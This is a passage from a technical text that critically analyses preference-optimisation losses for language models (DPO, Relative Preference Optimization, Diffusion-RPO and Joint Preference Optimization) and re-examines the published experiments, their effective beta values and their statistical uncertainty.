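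The prompt constant is also a reason not to treat every fall in probability as a fault. A chosen answer can be better than the rejected one and still have a true reward below β log Z(x), in which case even the ideal model would make it less likely. If its reward is 0.5, β log Z(x) is 0.8 and β is 0.1, its log-ratio should be −3, so the ideal model would produce it about a twentieth as often as before and give the freed probability to better answers.

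*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a stronger claim, that DPO inevitably makes chosen answers less likely. The argument is that, for answers drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence between the reference and the trained model, so it can never be positive. This applies only to chosen answers that are typical of the reference model, for instance because it has just been fine-tuned to imitate them. In the experiments with low CHES scores and with human-labelled refusals, the probability of the chosen answers rose.

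## Relative Preference Optimization: comparing answers across related prompts

DPO and CPO learn only from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) also compares the chosen answer to one prompt with the rejected answers to other prompts, and gives these comparisons more weight when the prompts are similar in meaning. *Relative Preference Optimization* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and reported higher win rates than with DPO. But the method also weakens the effect of beta, which may explain part of the gain.

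The idea comes from research on how people and organisations learn from failure. A relevant failure can be instructive even if it happened on a slightly different task. Yin and colleagues also had a practical reason, which is that two rated answers to the same question can be expensive to collect, for example in healthcare. A loss that works across prompts can instead compare a good answer to one question with a bad answer to another.

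### From a list of pairs to a matrix

Suppose a dataset contains the prompts "Explain the concept of photosynthesis" and "Describe the importance of sunlight in plant growth", each with a chosen and a rejected answer. DPO makes two comparisons, one per prompt. RPO makes four, because it also compares each prompt's chosen answer with the other prompt's rejected answer.

RPO compares answers within each small batch of training data. For a batch of M prompts, it arranges the comparisons in an M × M matrix, with a row for each chosen answer and a column for each rejected answer. The diagonal holds the same-prompt comparisons that DPO uses. Yin and colleagues trained on eight graphics processors with eight pairs on each. Every processor built its own matrix, so each made 64 comparisons where DPO would have made 8. The additional comparisons take little extra computation, since DPO already computes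 all 16 log-ratios and RPO only has to subtract them in more combinations.

Write a_i for the log-ratio of the chosen answer to prompt i, b_j for the log-ratio of the rejected answer to prompt j, and w_ij for the weight of their comparison. Then

s_ij = w_ij × β × (a_i − b_j)

loss = average over all i and j of −log σ(s_ij)

The method doesn't need pairs of answers to the same prompt, which form the matrix's diagonal. If the data consist of separate good and bad answers, the matrix has M rows and N columns and may contain no such pairs. To test this unpaired form, Yin and colleagues separated the answers in each preference pair, shuffled the dataset, and filled each batch with equal numbers of chosen and rejected answers. They kept the amount of training data the same.

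In the sunlight example, the RPO loss computes each answer's log-ratio under its own prompt. It only pushes the implicit reward of the good photosynthesis answer under the photosynthesis prompt above that of the bad sunlight answer under the sunlight prompt. Yin and colleagues instead say that RPO treats a poor answer to the sunlight prompt as a poor answer to the photosynthesis prompt as well. But the loss never computes the probability of the bad sunlight answer as a response to the photosynthesis prompt. RPO does lower the probability of the bad sunlight answer, but so does DPO when it reaches that pair.

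### Three ways to weight the comparisons

Under uniform weighting, every comparison in a row of N gets the weight 1/N. Diagonal weighting gives the same-prompt comparison a fixed share, such as 0.8, and divides the rest equally among the others, so it requires paired data. The main scheme uses a small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, to represent the meaning of each prompt as an embedding, and sets the weights according to how close two embeddings are:

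unnormalised weight = exp(−cos(f(x_i), f(x_j)) / τ)

Here f is the embedding model and τ (tau) is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights fall as prompts become less alike. RPO then divides the weights in each row by their total, so they sum to one.

In the formula, "cos" means cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The code that Yin and colleagues printed with the paper computes this distance and gives the smallest distance the largest weight. The formula is easy to misread because "cos" normally denotes cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way. On that reading, the most similar prompts would get the lowest weights.

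The following invented batch has eight prompts and a temperature of 0.5, the setting used for paired data. Of the seven other prompts, one is closely related to the prompt in question and six are not.

| Prompt of the rejected answer | Similarity | Distance | Before normalising | Weight | Weight if "cos" meant similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
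| Related prompt | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.549 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Each of six unrelated prompts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.065 | 0.15 |

The six unrelated prompts together have a weight of 0.39, as much as the same-prompt comparison. This is a milder filter than the phrase "related prompts" suggests, since even a prompt with a similarity of zero keeps 14 percent of the weight of a matched one. The algorithm also has no step that places similar prompts in the same batch, and eight prompts drawn at random from the 170,000 dialogues in the training set will often include no closely related ones. If a prompt has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the other seven, the same-prompt comparison has a weight of 0.46 and the other seven share 0.54.

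The code differs from the formulas only when it receives no embeddings, in which case it sets every weight to 1 instead of 1/N. Yin and colleagues don't say in the paper whether they used this setting to test uniform weighting. If they did, their uniform scores were eight times as large as the formula prescribes.

### What the extra comparisons add

Yin and colleagues do not analyse the gradient of their loss. The analysis here follows from their formulas.

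At the start of training, every log-ratio is zero, so every comparison has the same factor of one half. The upward push on a chosen answer is then proportional to the sum of the weights in its row, which is one, so every chosen answer gets the same push relative to the others as it would under DPO. The downward push on a rejected answer is proportional to the sum of the weights in its column, which is also one with uniform or diagonal weights and nearly one with embedding weights. In the batch above, if the unrelated prompts are also at 0.1 from each other, the column sums are 1.07 for the two related prompts and 0.98 for the other six.

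The first update therefore goes in almost exactly the same direction as DPO's. It is about an eighth of the size, because the loss averages over 64 comparisons, but Yin and colleagues used the RMSProp optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running average of its magnitude and so largely removes that difference. Comparing the good photosynthesis answer with seven more bad answers adds nothing at this point, because each comparison raises one answer and lowers another, and the total is the same however the good and bad answers are matched. This also suggests why the unpaired form can work at all, since training at first requires only labels for which answers are good and which are bad.

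The extra comparisons take effect later, through the curvature of the loss. Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss into −s/2, a regulariser and a constant, and the same split applies to each entry s in the matrix. The −s/2 terms add up to nearly the same total as in DPO, for the reason just described, so any new effect must come from the regulariser, log cosh(s/2). This is roughly s²/8 for small s and pulls each score back towards zero. In a cross-prompt comparison, it limits the gap in implicit reward between the chosen answer to one prompt and the rejected answer to another, which keeps the rewards for the two prompts near a common level.

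DPO does not link prompts in this way. Suppose a batch has two prompts with a similarity of 0.7, with τ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If both prompts have log-ratios of +2 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one, the RPO loss is 0.577. If the log-ratios for one prompt drop to −4 and −9, the RPO loss rises to 0.579, while the average DPO loss stays at 0.474. The penalty is small, but it discourages a fall in probability that affects one prompt and not the others.

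RPO can't prevent the log-ratios of all the answers from falling together. Subtracting 6 from every log-ratio in the batch leaves each difference a_i − b_j unchanged, so the loss doesn't change either. Under DPO, the log-ratios for each prompt can shift by a different amount without affecting the loss. Under RPO, the shift must be the same across the whole batch and, because batches mix prompts at random, in effect across the whole dataset. It is unknown whether this restriction reduces likelihood displacement in practice, because Yin and colleagues do not report what happened to the probabilities of the chosen answers.

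The similarity weights matter more here than in the first update. The pull of each comparison is proportional to the square of its weight, because the weight is inside the sigmoid. In the batch of eight, the squares are about 0.155 for the matched comparison, 0.047 for the related prompt and 0.025 in total for the six unrelated prompts. The related prompt supplies nearly two thirds of the cross-prompt pull, although it has just over a third of the cross-prompt weight.

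### A lower effective beta

Because the weights are inside the sigmoid, RPO also keeps pushing the two answers in a matched comparison apart for longer than DPO does. In the batch of eight, the matched comparison has a score of 0.39 × β × (a_i − b_i), the same as in DPO with a beta of 0.039 instead of 0.1. When the gap between the log-ratios reaches 10, DPO has reduced the weight on further updates from 0.5 to 0.27, but RPO has only reduced it to 0.40 for this comparison.

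The effect on a whole row is even stronger. If all chosen answers in the batch share one log-ratio and all rejected answers share another, then to second order RPO behaves like DPO with beta multiplied by the sum of the squared weights in the row. For the batch of eight, this sum is 0.227, so a nominal beta of 0.1 works like 0.023. It would work like 0.0125 with uniform weights of 1/8, and like 0.065 with diagonal weighting at 0.8.

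Yin and colleagues used the same nominal beta for RPO and DPO throughout, so their results reflect two differences between the methods. RPO adds comparisons between prompts, and it also allows the model to move further from the reference model.

### The prompt constant under the weights

When two answers come from different prompts, the correct margin includes the difference between the prompts' constants, but RPO omits this term. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the omission has little effect. Similar prompts should have similar constants, so the difference is small, and comparisons between dissimilar prompts get a low weight, so the difference has little influence.

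With the constants restored, the score would be

w_ij × [ β(a_i − b_j) + β(log Z(x_i) − log Z(x_j)) ]

The paper's appendix has Z instead of log Z, apparently by mistake, but this doesn't affect the argument. The weight multiplies the whole bracket, so it shrinks the useful part of the comparison and the error by the same factor.

In the earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt, low weights make the two comparisons across prompts less influential but no more accurate. The better answer to the easy prompt had a true reward of 1.00 and the worthless answer to the hard prompt had a reward of 0, so the correct margin is 1.00. The ideal model's implicit rewards for these answers are 0.01 and −0.16, which gives a margin of 0.17. A weight of 0.065 reduces the correct margin to 0.065 and the computed one to 0.011, which is still about a sixth of the correct one. In the opposite comparison, between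 the better answer to the hard prompt and the worthless answer to the easy one, the computed margin is 1.43 and the correct one is 0.60.

The defence is still partly right, because the constants don't affect the first update, and in the batch of eight the unrelated prompts account for only about a tenth of the total pull from curvature. But in a batch without related prompts, all the cross-prompt information comes from comparisons whose constants have little reason to agree. RPO can then suppress the error only by also losing the information that distinguishes it from DPO.

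Similar prompts also may not have similar constants. The constant reflects how well the reference model does on a prompt, while an embedding mainly reflects the prompt's topic. "What is 17 times 3?" and "What is 17,389 times 3,217?" would probably have similar embeddings, but a small model answers the first reliably and the second hardly ever. Yin and colleagues assumed the correlation without measuring it. They list the constant among the method's limitations and suggest that a neural network might estimate it for each prompt.

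### Results from 2024

Yin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers and then trained it for one pass over the preference data with β = 0.1. They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset for dialogue and OpenAI's collection of forum posts for summaries. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with the chosen answers in the held-out data. They also tested the Mistral model trained on the HH dialogues on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 general instructions. The table gives win rates in percent. KTO is a method for unpaired answers.

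| Method | HH, LLaMA2-7B | HH, LLaMA2-13B | HH, Mistral-7B | Summaries, Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.90 | 48.05 | 48.24 | 28.52 | 13.68 |
| DPO | 63.67 | 63.28 | 72.26 | 48.83 | 30.84 |
| KTO | 67.78 | 71.48 | 61.13 | 39.45 | 15.06 |
| RPO, unpaired | 61.33 | 70.31 | 75.00 | 50.39 | 31.24 |
| RPO, paired | 68.75 | 72.66 | 78.52 | 50.00 | 38.88 |

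The win rates for dialogue and summaries come from only 256 comparisons each. On the Mistral dialogue test, RPO won 201 and DPO won 185, a lead of 6.3 percentage points. The standard errors are 2.6 points for RPO and 2.8 for DPO, or 3.8 for the difference if the two results are independent. The lead is then about 1.6 standard errors, which isn't enough to rule out chance. If both models answered the same 256 prompts, as is likely, the standard error of the difference could be smaller. The lead would reach two standard errors if the models' verdicts differed on no more than about 64 prompts. Unrelated verdicts would be expected to differ on about 95, and the paper doesn't report the actual number.

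The summarisation result is effectively a tie. RPO won 128 comparisons and DPO won 125.

Other results are more favourable to RPO. It led DPO on all three models in the dialogue test. Across the three, RPO won 563 of its 768 comparisons and DPO won 510 of its 768, a lead of 6.9 points with a standard error of about 2.3. That standard error is somewhat too small because the models shared their test prompts. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the lead is 8.0 points, with a standard error of about 2.4. RPO-trained models probably won more often with these judges. But Yin and colleagues report no answer lengths and no correction for length on AlpacaEval 2.0, where judges tend to favour longer answers.

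The choice of settings also favours RPO a little. On LLaMA2-7B, the researchers tried three embedding models at three temperatures and obtained win rates between 65.2 and 68.8 percent. They adopted the best combination and reported its score, 68.75 percent, as the main result for that model. The whole range is little more than one standard error wide, so the differences between the settings are largely random.

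RPO's lead was also smaller when the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely token. On Mistral, it fell from 6.3 points to 1.8 points at a temperature of 0.3 and to 2.7 points at 0.7.

### Do related prompts explain the gain?

To show that similarity matters, Yin and colleagues compared the weighting schemes on the Mistral dialogue task.

| Training | Win rate (%) |
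|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26 |
| RPO, uniform weights | 68.36 |
| RPO, diagonal weights (0.8 on the same prompt) | 69.92 |
| RPO, embedding weights, unpaired | 75.00 |
| RPO, embedding weights, paired | 78.52 |

They conclude that only related prompts make useful comparisons. The gap between uniform and paired embedding weights is 10.2 points, or 2.6 standard errors, so the scheme seems to matter. But the weights make their explanation doubtful. In a random batch without closely related prompts, embedding weighting gives unrelated prompts about 0.54 of the weight, while diagonal weighting gives them only 0.2. If unrelated comparisons were harmful, diagonal weighting should have done better than embedding weighting, but it scored 8.6 points lower. The unpaired form's result is also hard to explain. In a batch with no related prompts, its weights are close to uniform and it has no same-prompt comparisons,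 yet it scored 6.6 points above uniform weighting on paired data.

The lower effective beta is a possible alternative explanation. Yin and colleagues also varied the nominal beta and the number of pairs per processor, both of which change the effective beta. The next table lists all of these runs in order of effective beta. The values for RPO are estimates that assume the other prompts in a batch have a similarity of 0.1.

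| Run on Mistral-7B | Estimated effective beta | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.8 | 0.80 | 58.59 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 64.85 |
| RPO, β = 0.8 | 0.20 | 63.67 |
| RPO, β = 0.5 | 0.13 | 68.36 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.10 | 72.26 |
| RPO, β = 0.1, 2 pairs per processor | 0.076 | 71.48 |
| RPO, β = 0.1, 4 pairs | 0.048 | 74.60 |
| RPO, β = 0.1, 6 pairs | 0.034 | 74.61 |
| RPO, β = 0.1, 8 pairs | 0.026 | 78.52 |

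The win rate rises steadily as the effective beta falls, with two exceptions that are well within the sampling error. DPO and RPO seem to lie on roughly the same curve. Yin and colleagues attribute the improvement with larger batches to a richer set of comparisons, and RPO's lead at each nominal beta to the method itself. A lower effective beta would produce both patterns even if comparing across prompts had no effect. If the uniform weighting run used the weights of 1 in the printed code, its effective beta would have been 0.1 and not 0.0125, which could also explain its poor result.

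Some results do not fit the idea that a lower effective beta explains the gains. Diagonal weighting had an effective beta of about 0.065 and should have scored slightly above DPO, but it scored 2.3 points below. In the temperature tests on LLaMA2-7B, the effective beta ranged from about 0.07 to 0.017 with no clear change in the win rate. Sampling error could hide a trend in either case. Running DPO with a beta of about 0.03 would test the idea directly, but Yin and colleagues tried only 0.1 and higher values. We therefore can't tell from their experiments how much of the gain comes from using related prompts and how much from a weaker constraint to stay close to the reference model.

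Yin and colleagues also tried embedding each prompt together with its answer. The win rate rose from 78.52 to 80.86 percent on dialogue but fell from 38.88 to 35.47 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0. They interpreted this as a loss of generality and continued to embed only the prompts, although neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

### Diffusion-RPO: the same idea for images

Some of the same researchers soon applied RPO to models that generate images from text. In *Diffusion-RPO*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of Stable Diffusion, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL. These are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. The probability of a finished image is impractical to compute because it depends on every path that could have led to the image. Gu and colleagues therefore apply the loss to single steps. In place of the log-ratio, they measure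 how much better the trained model predicts the noise in an image than the reference model does. To set the weights, they compare each prompt-image pair with the others using CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space.

They also moved the weight outside the sigmoid, because this gave better results:

loss for one comparison = −w_ij × log σ( β × (score of the chosen image − score of the rejected image) )

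The weights in a row still sum to one, so the first update again has nearly the same direction as in DPO. But the weight no longer multiplies beta, so the comparison with DPO is cleaner in this respect. Cross-prompt comparisons also have more influence, because their contribution to the update is now proportional to the weight instead of its square.

On ordinary image preferences, Diffusion-RPO made only small gains over Diffusion-DPO, the corresponding version of DPO. Gu and colleagues used automatic scorers trained to predict which images people like. On one set of test prompts, SD1.5 scored 27.37 with Diffusion-RPO and 27.23 with Diffusion-DPO on one of these scorers, HPS. Simple fine-tuning on the chosen images beat both with 27.88, which Gu and colleagues partly attribute to the training images being much better than SD1.5's own. SDXL scored 28.66 on HPS with Diffusion-RPO and 28.08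 with Diffusion-DPO, but the two were nearly level on another scorer, ImageReward, at 1.046 and 1.049. Gu and colleagues downloaded the Diffusion-DPO models rather than training their own, so differences in training may have contributed to the differences in scores.

They also trained the models to imitate particular styles. For each of three styles (Van Gogh, pencil sketch and winter), they took 10,000 images, restyled them with an editing model, and marked the restyled image as chosen and the original as rejected. They measured success by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images are statistically closer to the chosen ones. Varying the temperature of the weights had opposite effects on the two tasks:

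| SD1.5 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 5 | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference, HPS (higher is better) | 27.37 | 27.29 | 27.25 | 27.18 | 27.21 | 27.23 |
| Van Gogh style, FID (lower is better) | 31.96 | 16.26 | 13.66 | 13.82 | 13.25 | 47.47 |

At a temperature of 0.01, a difference in distance of 0.05 makes one comparison weigh about 150 times as much as another. Nearly all the weight should then go to the closest match, which is usually the rejected image for the same prompt. The best preference score therefore came from the setting closest to DPO. At temperatures of 1 and above, where comparisons between prompts have most of the weight, the score was about the same as Diffusion-DPO's. These results give little reason to attribute the gain to comparisons between prompts.

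Cross-prompt comparisons seem to have helped a great deal on the style task, and the results improved as the weights became almost uniform, so similarity between prompts was not the reason. Gu and colleagues point out that every pair in the dataset carries information about the style. Every restyled image is also better for this task than every original, whatever the two prompts, so all 64 judgements in a batch of eight are correct by construction. With ordinary dialogue, nobody has established that a chosen answer to one prompt is better than a rejected answer to another.

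The size of the style effect is uncertain. The FID compares images generated from the training prompts with the training images, so it measures how well the model fits its training data and is weak evidence of how it handles new prompts. Diffusion-RPO also beat Diffusion-DPO by 15 points at a temperature of 0.01, where the two methods should be similar, which suggests that something else differed between the runs. Without prior fine-tuning on the restyled images, both methods did worse than fine-tuning alone for every style and both models.

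### Which RPO did Atla run?

*Selecting a training objective for an AI evaluator* (Andrei, 2024), a report from the company Atla, appears to be an independent success for RPO. It describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge the outputs of other models. With RPO, the model reached 81.96 percent on RewardBench, a test of such judgements, and the scores it gave had an average correlation of 0.49 with the correct ones, compared with 0.43 for both DPO and supervised fine-tuning. DPO did best on another test, PreferenceCollection, with 98.89 percent. The report says RPO learns from semantically related prompts and unpaired answers, as Yin and colleagues' method does.

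But the post also says that its RPO loss combines supervised fine-tuning with DPO, while Yin and colleagues' loss has no fine-tuning term. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, describes a loss of this kind under the name RPO. Its `rpo_alpha` setting combines a fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers with a weighted DPO loss, without comparing answers across prompts.

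Atla's next publication makes the mix-up almost certain. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), on the evaluator the company released three months later, gives the loss as the DPO loss plus α times a likelihood term on the chosen answer. It credits this loss to *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper by Pang, Yuan and others, and lists α as "RPO α" in the training settings, with a final value of 1. Atla therefore very probably used the same loss in 2024, although that year's post does not give it. Its results support the likelihood term but provide no evidence about comparing answers across prompts.

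Results for other methods called RPO can cause the same confusion. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) reports that its RPO, which also adds a fine-tuning term to DPO, kept the probability of chosen answers higher than DPO did. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) reports that its method beat DPO by 2.5 to 6.6 points on a test of system instructions with Llama-3.1-8B.

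No known study has independently replicated the experiments by Yin and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote Diffusion-RPO. Some later comparisons omit RPO. For instance, *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tests its technique against eight earlier ones, including DPO, CPO and KTO, but not RPO.

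## Asking judges to compare answers to different questions

RPO assumes that the chosen answer to one prompt is better than the rejected answer to another. Nobody had checked this on ordinary dialogue until Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) asked human judges and ChatGPT to make such comparisons in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. The chosen answer won only a little more than half of the time. Bansal and colleagues also proposed Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), a loss for training on these judgements that raises the probability of the better prompt and answer together.

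As with the unpaired form of RPO, each prompt needs only one answer, which helps in languages with few speakers. The number of possible comparisons also grows with the square of the number of answers. Ten thousand prompts with one answer each allow about 50 million comparisons, all between answers to different prompts.

### What the judges saw

Each judge saw two prompts, each with an answer, and decided which answer served its prompt better. The instructions to human judges gave the example of comparing summaries of two different paragraphs and deciding which paragraph the model had summarised better. Judges could also rate the two answers as equally good or bad.

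The prompts were Reddit posts to summarise and single questions from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Both datasets have two answers per prompt, so Bansal and colleagues could also collect ordinary same-prompt judgements. For the cross-prompt judgements, they picked one of the two answers to each prompt at random and paired it with an answer to another prompt. ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 Turbo model of early 2024) made about 50,000 comparisons of both kinds for $100. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made 2,000 for $720, with two people judging each comparison.

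In one example, a dog owner asks why his dog keeps scratching when it has no fleas. One answer mentions several possible causes and recommends a vet, and the other guesses at dry skin and suggests a bath. Judges preferred the first answer. Another user asks for a good chili recipe. Judges preferred an answer that asks what kind of chili the user wants to one that claims to have no experience of cooking. When they then compared the two losing answers, they preferred the one suggesting a bath, because it at least answered the question. RPO doesn't use comparisons like this last one, because it only compares chosen answers with rejected ones.

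### How well the judges agreed

Agreement between judges was lower across prompts than within one, clearly so for summaries and hardly at all for dialogue.

| Agreement | Summaries: same prompt | Summaries: two prompts | Dialogue: same prompt | Dialogue: two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 69% | 62% | 70.1% | 68.8% |
| Between people and ChatGPT | 63% | 60% | 72% | 71% |

If the 2,000 human comparisons were spread evenly over the four settings, each figure for two people has a standard error of about 2 points. The drop of 7 points for summaries is then about 2.3 standard errors, and the drop of 1.3 points for dialogue is well within chance. (The paper's text puts average human agreement across prompts at 68 percent, but the figures in its own table average 65.4.)

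Bansal and colleagues emphasise that judges were decisive. When both answers had won on their own prompts, or both had lost, judges still picked a winner in 71 percent of cases. This shows that people are willing to make such comparisons, but not that their verdicts are reliable. ChatGPT's ties mean something different from a person's, because it was instructed to choose and the researchers recorded a tie when its choice changed after they swapped the order of the two answers. It was about as consistent across prompts as within them. It gave a stable verdict on roughly 65 percent of cross-prompt comparisons in both datasets, against 61 percent of same-prompt comparisons for summaries and 73 percent for dialogue.

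The comparisons that matter most for RPO pair an answer chosen on its own prompt with one rejected on another. The judges preferred the chosen answer in 52 percent of these, called 28 percent ties and preferred the rejected answer in 19 percent (figures are rounded). Leaving out the ties, they preferred the rejected answer about 27 percent of the time, contrary to RPO's assumption.

That is a lot of wrong labels, but same-prompt labels are noisy too. Two people disagree on about 30 percent of ordinary comparisons in these datasets, so some of the reversals probably come from mistakes in the original labels. The ties may be a bigger problem for inferred comparisons, because the loss pushes apart the scores of two answers that judges see as equal. Similarity weights would help only if ties and reversals were rarer between similar prompts, which Bansal and colleagues did not test.

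### A loss that includes the prompt

Suppose a judge considers answer y1 to prompt x1 better than answer y2 to prompt x2. Write π(x, y) for the probability that the model produces the prompt and then the answer, as one continuous text. The JPO loss is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(x1, y1) / π_ref(x1, y1)] − β log[π(x2, y2) / π_ref(x2, y2)] )

The probability of the whole text is the probability of the prompt times the probability of the answer given the prompt. Let a1 and a2 be the usual log-ratios of the answers, and u1 and u2 the log-ratios of the prompts, which measure how much more likely the trained model is to write each prompt than the reference model was. The margin is then

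margin = β(a1 − a2) + β(u1 − u2)

If the two prompts are the same, the second part is zero and JPO reduces to DPO. If they differ, every update changes the probability of the prompts as well as the answers. For example, training on the chili comparison makes the model less likely to write the evasive answer, and also less likely to write the prompt "Do you have any good chili recipes?"

At first sight this looks like a mistake, since nobody wants to train an assistant to write its users' questions. Bansal and colleagues call the second part a correction factor and give no further justification. But there is one, which follows from the derivation of DPO. Imagine a model that writes both prompt and answer, and apply the same objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, to the whole text. The same steps as before give

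r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(x, y) / π_ref(x, y)] + β log Z

where Z now sums over all prompts and all answers. It is a single number, the same for every text, so it cancels in every comparison. The JPO loss is therefore the exact Bradley-Terry likelihood for this imaginary model, even when the prompts differ.

Summing π_opt(x, y) over all answers gives the prompt's own probability, whose log-ratio is log Z(x) − log Z. The term β(u1 − u2) therefore equals β(log Z(x1) − log Z(x2)), the difference in prompt constants that RPO leaves out. Given a prompt, the ideal model's answers are the same as under DPO. In principle, then, JPO stores the prompt constant in the prompt's probability. Yin and colleagues had suggested using a separate neural network for that purpose.

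For the easy and hard prompts from the first section, the constants differed by 0.83 and β was 0.1, so the log-ratios of the two prompts must differ by 8.3. The model's probability of writing the easy prompt, relative to the hard one, would rise by a factor of about 4,000. With that change, the margin between the two better answers is the correct 0.40, and the useful answer to the hard prompt keeps its probability.

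### Whether the prompt term helps in practice

A chat assistant receives its prompts from users, so a change in how likely it is to write them does no direct harm. But a real training run has too little data to divide credit properly between prompt and answer. In Bansal and colleagues' data, each prompt appears in only about two cross-prompt comparisons, so a model can satisfy both by making the prompt more or less likely while learning almost nothing about how to answer it.

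Long prompts make this easier. A Reddit post is usually several times as long as its summary, so small changes in each token's probability add up. If the post has 400 tokens and each becomes about 5 percent more likely, the prompt's log-ratio rises by about 20. With β = 0.1, this gives a margin of 2, which reduces the weight on further updates from 0.5 to 0.12 before the summary's probability has changed.

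Same-prompt pairs limit the damage because the prompt's probability cancels, so the model can reduce the loss only by changing the probabilities of the answers. In their main runs, Bansal and colleagues trained on both kinds of comparison together. They also trained a summarisation model on cross-prompt comparisons alone, and it did nearly as well, so training evidently did more than change the prompts' probabilities. But they report no run without the prompt term and no measurements of the prompts' probabilities, so it is unclear whether the term improves training, harms it a little, or makes no difference.

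### Training results from 2024

Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on each dataset and then trained it with DPO, KTO or JPO, using preferences from ChatGPT. For 500 new prompts, ChatGPT also compared the models' answers with the datasets' reference answers. The win rates are averages over three training runs and three sampling temperatures.

| Method | Summaries (%) | Dialogue (%) |
|---|---|---|
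| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.8 | 57.4 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| KTO | 71.4 | 71.5 |
| JPO, both kinds of comparison | 72.9 | 75.0 |
| JPO, half of each kind, same total as DPO | 71.9 | – |
| JPO, cross-prompt comparisons only | 71.7 | – |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, but it had about twice as many comparisons. In a fairer test with an equal total, JPO still led by 4.2 points. More data would probably not have helped DPO much if it behaved like JPO, whose win rate changed by less than a point between 4,000 and 9,000 cross-prompt comparisons.

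With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. If the verdicts on the two models were independent, the leads of 5.2, 3.3 and 4.2 points would be 1.8, 1.2 and 1.4 standard errors of the difference. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models answered the same prompts and JPO led at every temperature on both tasks. Averaging over runs and temperatures also removes some noise, but not the noise from the choice of prompts.

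A more serious difficulty is that KTO, which apparently had no cross-prompt judgements to learn from here, came within 1.5 points of JPO on summaries. Most of JPO's lead over DPO on that task may therefore have little to do with asking judges to compare answers across prompts. The case for JPO is stronger on dialogue, where KTO did no better than DPO.

ChatGPT supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, so a model can score well by learning preferences particular to ChatGPT. This does not obviously favour JPO over DPO, since both were trained on ChatGPT's preferences, but it is unclear whether people would see the difference between them. ChatGPT agreed with human judges on only 60 percent of the cross-prompt comparisons of summaries.

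On AlpacaEval 2, the JPO model beat the DPO model by 1.8 points after a correction for length, but this is thin evidence for collecting cross-prompt judgements, because the experiment used none. Instead, Bansal and colleagues paired chosen answers from the UltraFeedback dataset with rejected answers to other prompts, as RPO does. This pairing relies on an assumption that their own judges had contradicted in almost half of cases. They also tried three learning rates for JPO but took DPO's settings from a published recipe.

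### Why wider gaps could make better labels

The lower agreement on summaries conflicts with a theoretical argument by Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, that cross-prompt labels should be *more* accurate. They observe that judges make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. A model's answers to the same prompt are often close, while its answers to different prompts are usually further apart because it handles some prompts better than others.

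They study the reward models used in RLHF. A reward model computes a score directly from a prompt and its answer instead of deriving it from a log-ratio, so comparing answers to different prompts doesn't require dropping a prompt constant. Cross-prompt labels also provide information about the level of the rewards on one prompt relative to another, which same-prompt labels cannot provide.

The argument treats a judge's accuracy as a function of the gap g between the true rewards. In their main example, the judge is right with probability σ(k × g), where k measures skill. At k = 0 the judge guesses, and for very large k the judge is always right. Sun and colleagues then prove that labels on random cross-prompt pairs are on average at least as accurate as labels on random same-prompt pairs. The proof has two steps:

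- If the average quality of the answers differs between two prompts, the gaps between their answers tend to be wider. For this step, the rewards on each prompt must have a symmetric distribution with a single peak.
- If the answers to one prompt vary more than the answers to the other, mixing the prompts also helps. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, same-prompt gaps have standard deviations of 1.41 and 4.24, which average 2.83. The cross-prompt gap has one of 3.16. For this step, the distributions must have the same shape, and each further increase in the gap must add less to the judge's accuracy than the one before.

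The table below shows the size of the effect when the rewards on each prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the prompts' averages also have a standard deviation of 1, and k = 1. The last row also assumes two equally skilled judges who make their mistakes independently.

| | Same prompt | Two random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference in reward | 1.41 | 2.00 |
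| Labels that are correct | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Agreement between two judges | 64% | 70% |

(Sun and colleagues print 67.5 percent for the same-prompt case, but their own formula gives 72.5.)

The theorem also assumes that a judge is equally skilled whether the prompts are the same or different. This could fail under Sun and colleagues' own model of judging, in which each judge adds a personal bias to the true reward of each answer. Part of that bias may depend only on the prompt. For example, one judge may think little of any answer to a trivial question, and another may be impressed by any answer on a technical subject. This part of the bias cancels when both answers have the same prompt, but adds noise to the verdict when the prompts differ.

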